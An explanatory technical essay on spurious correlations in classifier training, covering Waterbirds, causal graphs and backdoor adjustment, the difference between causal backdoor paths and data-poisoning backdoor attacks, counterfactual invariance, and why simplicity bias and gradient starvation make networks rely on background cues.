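# Spurious correlations and backdoor paths in training data as sources of classifier vulnerability

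## Classifiers, false cues and the two meanings of "backdoor"

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cow" or "camel". Engineers collect correctly labelled examples and adjust the program's parameters until its answers match the labels. The method works well, but cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a program that responds to grass can score nearly as well on the examples as one that responds to the shape of the cow. Such a program may mislabel a cow on a beach. The link between grass and label is a spurious correlation, a statistical association that can vanish or reverse when circumstances change. An attacker who can alter a false cue, or plant a new one in the training examples, can deliberately make the classifier fail.

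### Standard training

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters. The loss $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer on $x$ gets worse. Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the parameters with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

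If later examples come from the same source as the training examples, a low average error in training should carry over to them. The formula doesn't specify how the classifier should reach its answer. A training set of birds contains pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives this loose definition of the task as the first reason classifiers learn false cues.

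*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) makes the same point with a definition. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With the label $y$ coded as +1 or −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, meaning that it correlates with the label. Standard training can lower the loss with any useful feature, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over an equally predictive pattern that no person would notice. This explains why a classifier can use the grass, but it is harder to explain why it would do so when the cow is in plain view.

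### Waterbirds

A causal feature, such as an animal's shape, belongs to the class and stays tied to the label when circumstances change. A background feature, such as the scenery, accompanies the class in the data without belonging to it. Papers also call causal features "core" or "content" features, and background features "spurious", "style" or "nuisance" features. The division depends on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird itself would be the false cue.

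Much of the research on this problem uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut out birds from an existing photograph collection of 200 species and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

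Two labels and two kinds of scenery make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, a little over 1%. A rule that classifies by scenery alone gets 95% of the training images right, but it gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group it handles worst, is therefore zero. Researchers report this measure next to the average because a high average can hide such failures. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

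In the test set, by contrast, half of the birds of each class stand on land and half on water, partly because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. The published average weights the groups by their proportions in the training set, so it still gives a high score to a model that relies on the background. Such a difference between training data and later data is called a distribution shift. Waterbirds has a mild form called a group shift, in which the four groups stay the same and only their proportions change.

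Waterbirds is still in use, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes it as a common test of robustness. Some of its labels were wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version. The pasted backgrounds are cruder than real scenery, but the experimenter knows exactly which cue is false and how strongly it correlates with the label, which is rarely true of photographs from the web.

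### Reading a causal graph

Shape and scenery both predict the label, so we can't distinguish them by correlation alone. Causal graphs add assumptions about which variables influence which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that A may influence B directly. A missing arrow is the stronger claim because it rules out direct influence, whereas an arrow only allows for an influence of unknown strength, as Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics*. Whoever draws the graph has to base these claims on knowledge of the subject.

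A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the individual arrows point. An open path carries statistical association from one end to the other and a blocked path does not. Which it is depends on the nodes in between:

- In a chain, A → M → B, the path is open. Holding M fixed, for instance by looking only at cases with the same value of M, blocks it.
- In a fork, A ← Z → B, the common cause Z is a confounder. This path is open too, so A and B correlate although neither influences the other, and holding Z fixed blocks it.
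- In A → C ← B, the common effect C is a collider, and the path is blocked from the start. Holding C fixed, or an effect of C, opens it.

Selecting examples by a collider, a common effect of two variables, can create a correlation between the variables even if they are independent. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently. If we keep only the tosses in which at least one coin shows tails, a head on the first coin guarantees a tail on the second. A dataset can acquire a correlation in the same way if its makers choose examples by a common effect of two features.

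*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses birds to illustrate the fork. A bird's build and abilities influence where it lives and also determine whether people count it as a waterbird, which gives scenery ← bird → label. The survey also warns that many machine learning papers use "confounder" to mean the false cue, here the scenery, although in the causal sense the confounder is the bird.

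A backdoor path from X to Y is a path between them that starts with an arrow into X, such as the path from scenery to label through the bird. The name comes from *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995), where such paths enter X "through the back door". An open backdoor path makes X and Y correlate even when X has no effect on Y.

### Seeing and setting

$P(Y \mid X=x)$ is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x, while $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is the probability of Y if someone forced X to equal x in every case. Pearl's 1995 paper, which writes "set" where later work writes "do", defines this intervention as replacing the mechanism that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this erases all arrows into X, which removes every backdoor path.

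In ordinary photographs, a bird pictured with water is much more likely to be a waterbird. But pasting a lake behind a randomly chosen bird doesn't change the bird, so the probability of a waterbird given *do*(water) is just the overall share of waterbirds. The Waterbirds test set approximates this intervention because its backgrounds are independent of the bird.

Where nobody can intervene, it is sometimes possible to calculate the answer from observations. Suppose a set of variables Z contains no effect of X, and holding Z fixed blocks every backdoor path from X to Y. Then, as Pearl proved,

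$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{z} P(y \mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

This is backdoor adjustment. The ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ is the same sum with $P(z \mid x)$ in place of $P(z)$. The adjustment therefore differs only in weighting each value of the confounder by how common it is overall, rather than by how common it is alongside x.

*CausalVAD* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, starts from the observation that conventional supervised learning optimises the observational probability, the version without the *do*. That probability mixes the causal effect with whatever comes in through the backdoor path. More data from the same source would not help, because the source itself contains the false association. No statistical test on the data alone can identify the confounders either. Pearl argues in the 2009 paper that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational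 data cannot check. For a classifier, someone therefore has to supply the knowledge that scenery is only background, through the choice of data, group labels or a graph.

### Three attacks

So far nobody has meant any harm. Attackers on classifiers differ in when they act and in what they can change.

To make an **adversarial example**, the attacker waits until training is over, takes an input that the classifier gets right and alters it slightly, often by less than a person can see, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The training data and the parameters stay as they were. The best-known defence, adversarial training, builds such alterations into the fitting:

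$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;(x+\delta,\,y))\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the current model's highest loss on each example under any perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these worst-case losses over the data. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the expression reduces to the average loss of standard training. The formula keeps the label $y$ for the altered input, so it assumes $\varepsilon$ is too small to turn one class into another.

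A **delusive attack** alters the training data before the model is trained. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. The attacker receives a clean training set and may shift any input by at most $\varepsilon$, but must leave the correct labels unchanged. The defender trains on the result, and the attack succeeds to the extent that the trained model fails on clean data. Ordinary data cleaning does not catch the attack, because an expert who rechecks the labels finds them correct. Other papers call these availability attacks, or call the altered data "unlearnable".

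In a **backdoor attack**, the attacker alters some of the training data and later alters inputs to the trained model. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives an example in which the attacker stamps a red square, the trigger, on a small fraction of the training images and changes their labels to "dog". The trained model still recognises a horse, but answers "dog" when the attacker adds the red square to the image. The attack is designed to preserve normal behaviour on ordinary inputs so that an owner who tests the model on clean data notices nothing wrong. *BadGraph* (2025) credits Gu and colleagues with introducing such attacks on image classifiers in 2017. Some later versions leave the labels unchanged and put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class.

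| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial example | After training | The input to classify, slightly | An error on that input |
| Delusive attack | Before training | Training inputs, slightly; labels stay correct | Poor accuracy on clean data |
| Backdoor attack | Before training, then again at use | Some training inputs, often with their labels; later, the input to classify | A chosen answer whenever the trigger is present |

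*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is an official taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. According to the OECD's summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion. Delusive and backdoor attacks both count as poisoning, although a delusive attack ruins the model's ordinary accuracy and a backdoor attack is designed to preserve it.

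### A backdoor path is not a backdoor attack

The two meanings of "backdoor" are unrelated. A backdoor path is a feature of a causal graph, and it can exist even when nobody has tampered with the data, for example because ducks live near water. In a backdoor attack, a person tampers with a training set. This use of the word comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The terms are easy to confuse because both now appear in the same literature. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) notes that backdoor adjustment has become popular in machine learning.

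Some authors use backdoor paths to model backdoor attacks, which makes the two meanings easier to confuse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, draw a graph with the image X, the label Y and the attack B. The arrow X → Y stands for the legitimate link between an image's content and its correct label. The attacker adds triggers to images, which gives B → X, and changes labels, which gives B → Y. The attack is therefore a confounder, and X ← B → Y is a backdoor path in Pearl's sense.

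The model fits the red-square attack well. It fits less well when the attacker leaves the labels alone, because the attack (B) then has no influence on the label (Y). The attacker instead picks images because of their label, so the arrow should run from Y to B. Descriptions of the model also tend to be inaccurate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) presents this defence as treating the trigger as the confounder, but the confounder in the graph is the attack, since the red square itself does not change any labels.

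If the defender knew which images the attacker had altered, they could apply backdoor adjustment directly by summing over two cases, poisoned and clean. But the defender doesn't know, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that B is too hard to detect and measure for the formula to be usable. They therefore use the causal analysis to set a goal, a classifier whose internal representation contains no information about B, which they have to reach by other means.

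## How a background feature comes to predict the label

Grass predicts cows in photographs, although changing the background does not change the animal. According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, two variables correlate because one causes the other or because something else causes both. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to programs that estimate age from molecular measurements. A correlation in a dataset can also come from selective collection of examples or from chance in a small sample. Identifying the source matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

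### A common cause

Suppose photographs of farm animals come from two regions, one wet and one dry, and the wet region has both more grass and more cows. The causal graph is grass ← region → animal. Grass and animal don't influence each other, but the path through the region is open.

Let half of the pictures come from each region. In the wet region 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the backgrounds are grass. In the dry region both figures are 10%. Within each region, animal and background are independent. Half of all pictures then show grass, and

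$$P(\text{cow}\mid\text{grass})=\frac{0.5\times0.9\times0.9+0.5\times0.1\times0.1}{0.5}=\frac{0.41}{0.5}=0.82$$

Someone who guesses "cow" whenever there is grass, and "not a cow" otherwise, is right 82% of the time without looking at a single animal. Backdoor adjustment, which averages over the regions as they occur overall, gives a different number:

$$P(\text{cow}\mid do(\text{grass}))=\sum_{r}P(\text{cow}\mid\text{grass},r)\,P(r)=0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5=0.5$$

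This is the overall share of cows. The ordinary conditional probability is higher, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because 90% of the pictures with grass come from the wet region. *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022), a survey of causal methods, prints the adjustment formula with $P(Y \mid X)$ on the left instead of $P(Y \mid do(X))$. With the numbers here, that version would equate 0.82 with 0.5.

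The correlation would disappear if the animals were pasted onto random backgrounds, or in a region with a different combination of grass and cows. In a third region, where 90% of the pictures have grass but only 10% have cows, guessing the animal from the grass is right for only 18% of the pictures.

The adjustment also requires a record of the region. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of language-model agents that store past experiences and retrieve them later, separates "explicit" confounding, where the common cause is in the data, from "unmeasured" confounding, where it is not. In its example of explicit confounding, an agent does household tasks in a simulation. A task that involves heating something leads the agent to retrieve memories that mention a microwave, and also makes the microwave the right place to go. The agent can start going to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory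 mentions one. Because the type of task is recorded, an analyst can compare cases within one type and see that the memory gives no further information about where to go. An analyst can't make that comparison if the common cause is a user's unstated preference, because the data has no record of it.

### Selective collection

Now suppose that cows and grass are independent in the world and that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of all pictures. An editor keeps every picture that looks typical, with a cow on grass or another animal elsewhere, but only one in nine of the mismatched ones. The graph is grass → kept ← animal. A dataset contains only kept pictures, which holds the collider fixed and opens the path:

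$$P(\text{cow}\mid\text{grass},\text{kept})=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.25/9}=0.9$$

Grass comes to predict the label only if the editor's choice depends on the combination of animal and background. If the editor threw out half of all cow pictures regardless of background, cows would make up a third of the pictures with grass and a third of those without, so grass would still not predict the label.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset of film reviews that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the dataset, whatever the public thinks of the genre.

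Keeping all the mismatched pictures would prevent the correlation. Anyone who knows the editor's rule can also remove the correlation afterwards by counting each remaining mismatched picture nine times. Adjusting for the region would not help, because the region does not contribute to the correlation.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation world-induced if it exists outside the dataset and sampling-induced if the collection process creates it. You can't tell which it is from the counts alone. If the editor kept about 22% of the mismatched pictures instead of 11%, the dataset would have 41% cows on grass, 41% other animals elsewhere and 9% for each kind of mismatch, the same proportions as in the two-region example.

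### A label that causes features

Farmers put up fences because they keep cows, so a fence in a picture predicts a cow. The causal graph is cow → fence, and the correlation arises without any common cause or selection. Removing the fence from the picture doesn't change whether the animal is a cow. The correlation breaks when cows live without fences or when fences hold other animals.

A well-known case comes from natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Annotators for the MNLI dataset were given a label and asked to write a sentence to match it. For contradictions, they often used words like "not", so the label influenced the words. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with contradiction in such crowdsourced data but not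 in text produced under more natural conditions.

### Chance

Two variables with no open path between them can still correlate in a finite sample. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a correlation between the phase of the moon and air pollution that disappears in a new sample.

The risk of a chance match grows with the number of features. If there are 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, about ten of them will match the label in all of ten pictures (10,000/2¹⁰). With twenty pictures, the chance that even one feature matches every time is about one in a hundred. More data from the same source therefore fixes this problem, but not correlations that arise in other ways. A rare class remains at risk even in a large dataset, because its few pictures may share an irrelevant feature by chance.

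### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The causal direction between input and label affects which parts of what a classifier has learned still hold when the data change. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call prediction causal if the input causes the label and anticausal if the label causes the input. Anticausal prediction is common. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and a program has to infer the digit from that image.

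In the same way, a cow's shape is an effect of its class, so the term "causal feature" is a little misleading.

Schölkopf and colleagues base their argument on the assumption that the process that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. A change in one therefore gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In causal prediction, where the input causes the label, the mechanism is P(label | input), which should stay the same when the mix of inputs changes, although a model trained on very few inputs of some type may still do badly on them. In anticausal prediction, where the label causes the input, the mechanism is P(input | label). It stays the same when a class becomes rarer or more common, but P(label | input) changes.

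Suppose a fence appears in 80% of pictures with cows and 20% of pictures without them. If half of the pictures show cows, a picture with a fence shows a cow with probability 0.8. If only one picture in ten shows a cow and the fence rates stay the same, that probability falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. A classifier that learned the 0.8 from the first collection will be overconfident on the second, but anyone who knows the new share of cows can correct it with Bayes' rule.

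Schölkopf and colleagues predicted that, under the assumption, extra inputs without labels should help only if the label causes the input or the two share a cause, because these inputs give more information about which inputs occur. To test this, the team sorted datasets from earlier studies by causal direction and compared the published results. Among 31 regression datasets, the unlabelled inputs reduced the error in all seven that the team considered anticausal (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference in the nine it considered causal (p = 0.65). That fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak. The team relied on its own judgement to sort the datasets, 0.0156 is the lowest value the test can give for seven datasets, and a high p-value does not prove there was no effect. The theory also assumes no unobserved confounders, so it does not cover the two-region example if nobody recorded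 the region.

The causal direction between input and label is often debatable. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* treats the pixels as the cause, because annotators look at a picture and then label it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that many language tasks allow either direction, since the writer may have had the label in mind or an annotator may have chosen it after reading the text. The direction depends on what the label records. If it records the species in front of the camera, the label is a cause of the picture, but if it records an annotator's opinion of a blurry photograph, the picture is the cause.

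### Counterfactual invariance

A good cow detector should give the same answer if only the background changes. Veitch and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let Z be the background feature, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z and all else equal. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

A photograph shows a cow on one background only, so ordinary data contain no pairs on which to check this. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what an invariant classifier must look like in data that do exist. The answer is a statistical independence, and which one depends on the graph:

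| Direction | Source of the link between background and label | An invariant classifier's answers are independent of the background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | Within each label |
| Input causes label | Common cause, no selection | Overall |
| Input causes label | Selection, no common cause | Within each label |

In the last row, the link must also be "purely spurious", meaning that the parts of the input that the background influences add no information about the label once the background and the rest of the input are known.

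The two-region example belongs in the top row if the label is the species. Within each species, shape is independent of grass, so the answers of a classifier that uses only shape are too. Overall, its answers still depend on grass. A flawless classifier answers "cow" for 82% of the pictures with grass and 18% of those without, because those are the proportions that show cows. Making its answers independent of grass overall would require it to make mistakes.

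The causation runs the other way when a classifier predicts from a product review's text how many readers will vote it helpful, because the text influences the votes. Suppose the prediction should not depend on whether the review is favourable. Book buyers may be both more cheerful and more generous with votes, which makes the type of product a common cause of mood and votes. The path from the quality of the writing to the reviewer's mood is then quality → votes ← product → mood. Votes are a collider on this path, so quality and mood are independent overall but correlate among reviews with many votes. The within-label condition would therefore penalise a good classifier here.

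If selection creates the link instead, the path is quality → votes → kept ← mood. Selecting on "kept" opens this path, and holding votes fixed blocks it again.

Experiments by Veitch and colleagues support this. They marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the marks correlated with the star rating. Reviewers write to explain their rating, so the label causes the text. Switching the marks changed 1.4% of predictions when the model had been penalized for depending on the marks within each label, and 2.8% for the best model penalized for depending on them overall. On another set of reviews where the label causes the text, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did.

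In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) proved that no single independence condition works for every graph. They also tested this on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label while their rotation varied independently. When both changed between training and test, a method given each feature's relation to the label reached 54.1% accuracy, against 39.6% for the best of four standard alternatives. With two labels, 54.1% is barely better than guessing, so knowing the right condition does not guarantee a good classifier. Kaur and colleagues show that data from several environments can sometimes reveal the type of relation. In general, though, someone has to supply it.

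Meeting the right condition does not prove invariance either. Suppose half of the animals in a dataset are cows, whatever the background, and a classifier answers "cow" if a picture has a cow's shape or grass but not both. It answers "cow" for half of the pictures with grass and half of those without, so its answers are independent of grass overall. Yet adding or removing grass reverses every answer. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) concludes that conditional independence also gives little assurance of how invariant a classifier is.

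Invariance can also reduce a classifier's accuracy. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail, even if using it would improve predictions in every setting. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the invariant classifier is the best choice for the worst case if the association is purely spurious, but not in general.

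### What should count as spurious

The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this definition excludes the grass, because grass raises the probability of a cow from 0.5 to 0.82. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, so the strength of a correlation cannot determine whether it is spurious.

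Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if it is not causal. This definition correctly includes the correlation with grass, but it also includes correlations that remain useful for prediction. In an example from Bell and Wang, the moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night. Holding back the tide would not darken the sky, so the correlation between tides and brightness is spurious by this definition. Moonlight would still predict the tides fairly well, because the moon's cycle is regular.

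Eisenstein separates two meanings of "spurious", "non-causal" and "non-robust", and mentions an argument that connects them. Changes in the world tend to affect only a few mechanisms at a time, and how often things occur together changes more easily than what they mean. For example, reviewers in some places may dislike pizza, but hardly any reviewers use "amazing" as an insult. A non-causal correlation is therefore more likely to break, though it need not.

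A feature can also matter without being correlated with the label. Suppose half of all favourable reviews say that the food "is delicious" and half that it "isn't disappointing", while unfavourable ones are split evenly between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". No single word predicts whether a review is favourable, yet replacing either word in one of these phrases with its opposite reverses the verdict.

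In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) examine features that carry information about the class. They ask how likely the label is to change if the feature changes (necessity), and how likely the feature is to produce the label when added to an example that lacks both (sufficiency). A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" in an inference task is far from sufficient for a contradiction, but deleting it often changes the right answer. Researchers had treated "not" as spurious because annotators did overuse it, but a program that ignores it cannot do the task. When Joshi and colleagues removed such necessary features from a model's internal representation, its performance fell significantly. They count a feature as spurious unless it is sufficient in every context, and they concede that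 this very strict definition may make every feature in language spurious.

Whether a feature counts as background depends on the task as well as the feature, as in the case of birds sorted by habitat. Bell and Wang give a less obvious example from the image collection ImageNet, a photograph of an angler holding a tench. ImageNet has a label for the fish but none for the angler, so the person counts as background despite filling much of the picture. With a different list of labels, the person would be the object to classify.

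A more basic objection is that prediction doesn't need causes. If the world never changes, any stable correlation is enough. Schölkopf and colleagues accept this for storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. A program may use stork numbers to predict births, though a government could not raise the birth rate by breeding storks. The same is true of the grass in the two regions. Suppose the photographs are so blurred that shape identifies the animal only 75% of the time. Following the grass then gives 82% accuracy in those regions, and a classifier that ignores it does worse. In the third region, however, following the grass gives only 18% accuracy. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes this trade-off as well known in statistics: choosing features causally need not give the lowest error on familiar data, but may help when the correlations between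 features change.

Researchers disagree about whether restricting a model to causes of the outcome helps it generalize in practice. In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 tasks with tabular data from areas such as health, employment and education. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train models in one and test them in another. Models that used all available features were always more accurate than models restricted to causes of the outcome, both in the training domain and in the new one. The causal models' accuracy also fell at least as much between domains.

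*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that many of the non-causal features were stable across these domains, so models benefited from them, and that the relation between some causal features and the outcome had shifted. The reply explains the result, but it also concedes that a feature can be a cause and still be unreliable, so showing that a feature is a cause doesn't show that it is stable. The study's domains also differed for ordinary reasons, and nobody was choosing the non-causal features to fool the model. A feature that is stable under such shifts may still be easy for an attacker to change.

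Bell and Wang examined 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 (4%) used the causal definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%) or is not what a person would use (18%), and some papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that papers citing generalisation rarely name the conditions to which a model should generalise. No model can work under all conditions, since for any correlation one can imagine a world without it.

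People choose the task and the range of conditions, but once they have chosen, whether a correlation holds up is a matter of fact. Grass is a legitimate clue for counting cows in more photographs from the same two regions, but it is spurious for a detector that has to work in the third region or against someone who can edit the background.

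## Why training relies on the background when the object would suffice

A correlation between grass and cows does no harm if the classifier ignores the grass. If the animals in the pictures are blurred, ignoring the grass would lower accuracy, so we would expect the classifier to learn to use it. It is harder to explain why classifiers also rely on the scenery when the animal's shape would be enough to classify every training image correctly.

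### Two noisy cues are better than one

Suppose a program reduces each picture to two numbers, $z_1$ for the animal's shape and $z_2$ for the scenery. On average, $z_1$ is +1 for cows and −1 for other animals, while $z_2$ is +2 on grass and −2 elsewhere. Each varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The separability of a feature is the squared distance, in standard deviations, from either average to the midpoint between them. It is 1 for shape ($m_1$) and 4 for scenery ($m_2$), so grass is easier to distinguish from other scenery than cows are from other animals.

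Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, restate an earlier result about this model before using it to study adversarial perturbations. Take the linear classifier that is most accurate on the training distribution. Here it answers "cow" if $z_1 + 2\tau z_2$ is positive, where $\tau$ measures its reliance on the background. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

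$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1+\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right)\ \text{on matching pictures,}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right)\ \text{on reversed ones.}$$

A matching picture shows a cow on grass or another animal elsewhere. In each fraction, the numerator is the average score in favour of the correct label and the denominator is the standard deviation of that score. The value of $\tau$ depends on the share $\zeta$ of training pictures that match:

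$$\tau=\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\frac{m_1m_2\tau}{m_1+\tau^2m_2}\right)$$

Solving this for three values of $\zeta$ gives:

| Matching share in training | $\tau$ | Accuracy on matching pictures | Accuracy on reversed pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 0.45 | 98.1% | 28.0% |
| 100% | 1 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

In the first row, the background is useless and the classifier uses shape alone. With perfect correlation, the average score on a matching picture is 1 + 4 = 5 with a standard deviation of √5, which gives 98.7% accuracy. On a reversed picture, the average score is 1 − 4 = −3 and accuracy drops to 9.0%. A classifier that used only shape would get 84.1% of each kind right.

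Training is working as intended here, because standard training minimizes average error and using the scenery cuts that error from 15.9% to 1.3%. The classifier relies more on the clearer cue. If shape had separability 4 and scenery 1, the classifier trained under perfect correlation would again score 98.7% on matching pictures, but 91.0% on reversed ones.

In a sharp photograph, the animal's shape leaves little doubt about whether it is a cow, so a classifier could reach almost the same accuracy without using the grass.

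### Simple cues come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when more complex ones fit as well. This often helps, because simple rules tend to carry over to new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strong this bias can be. They stacked handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset on top of small photographs from CIFAR-10, always placing a 0 above a car in one class and a 1 above a truck in the other. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart almost perfectly, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

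The team trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these stacked images. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random, which broke the link between that half and the label. They measured how well each network's scores still separated the classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four networks scored 1.00 with random photographs but only 0.50 to 0.52 with random digits, so they had used only the digit.

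Because the digit was a perfect cue, the networks could reach full accuracy from it alone. Shah and colleagues therefore also built artificial data in which the simple feature allows only 95% accuracy, while each of several complex features determines the label completely. A single straight boundary is enough to use the simple feature, whereas each complex feature requires a boundary of several pieces. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy on test data from the same source. Adding the simple feature made the networks rely on it exclusively and lowered their test accuracy to about 95%, even after a search over training settings. They still classified over 98% of the training examples correctly, probably by memorising some of the exceptions.

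*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the stacking experiment with ten digits and ten kinds of object. When the digits and objects no longer matched, the network's answers agreed with the digit about 99% of the time.

Part of the explanation lies in gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. It makes many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. With the common logistic loss, the influence of an example on the next change is proportional to

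$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}$$

where the margin $\gamma$ is the network's score in favour of the correct label. At the start, $\gamma$ is near 0 and the factor is 0.5. Suppose the network picks up on grass first, and the grass alone raises the margin of a typical cow picture to 5. The factor is then about 0.007. The picture contains just as much information about the cow's shape as before, but it now has hardly any influence on what the network learns.

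*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analysed a class in which one feature is more frequent than another. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one, an effect the paper named gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points made a straight line sufficient, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation and a different optimiser did not change this.

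These examples are small, and for a long time no proof covered the whole course of training in a nonlinear network. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give one for a two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, so neither one alone predicts the label. The third number is the false cue, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

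The network's weights on the false cue grow exponentially. The margins on the matching examples soon become large, so learning slows down and the true rule stays suppressed. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on the matching examples and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the true rule if the false cue were absent. The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows, so it covers only extreme correlations. For a constant $\lambda$, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the true rule, in a separate set of neurons, but does not unlearn the false cue.

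*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for the early stages of training, using the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as nearly linear in its parameters. However, later training steps can undo earlier ones. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), a network trained on coloured digits with large steps relied more and more on colour until a single large update reset this reliance. The paper attributes the reset to misclassified digits of the "wrong" colour, which have negative margins and therefore a strong influence.

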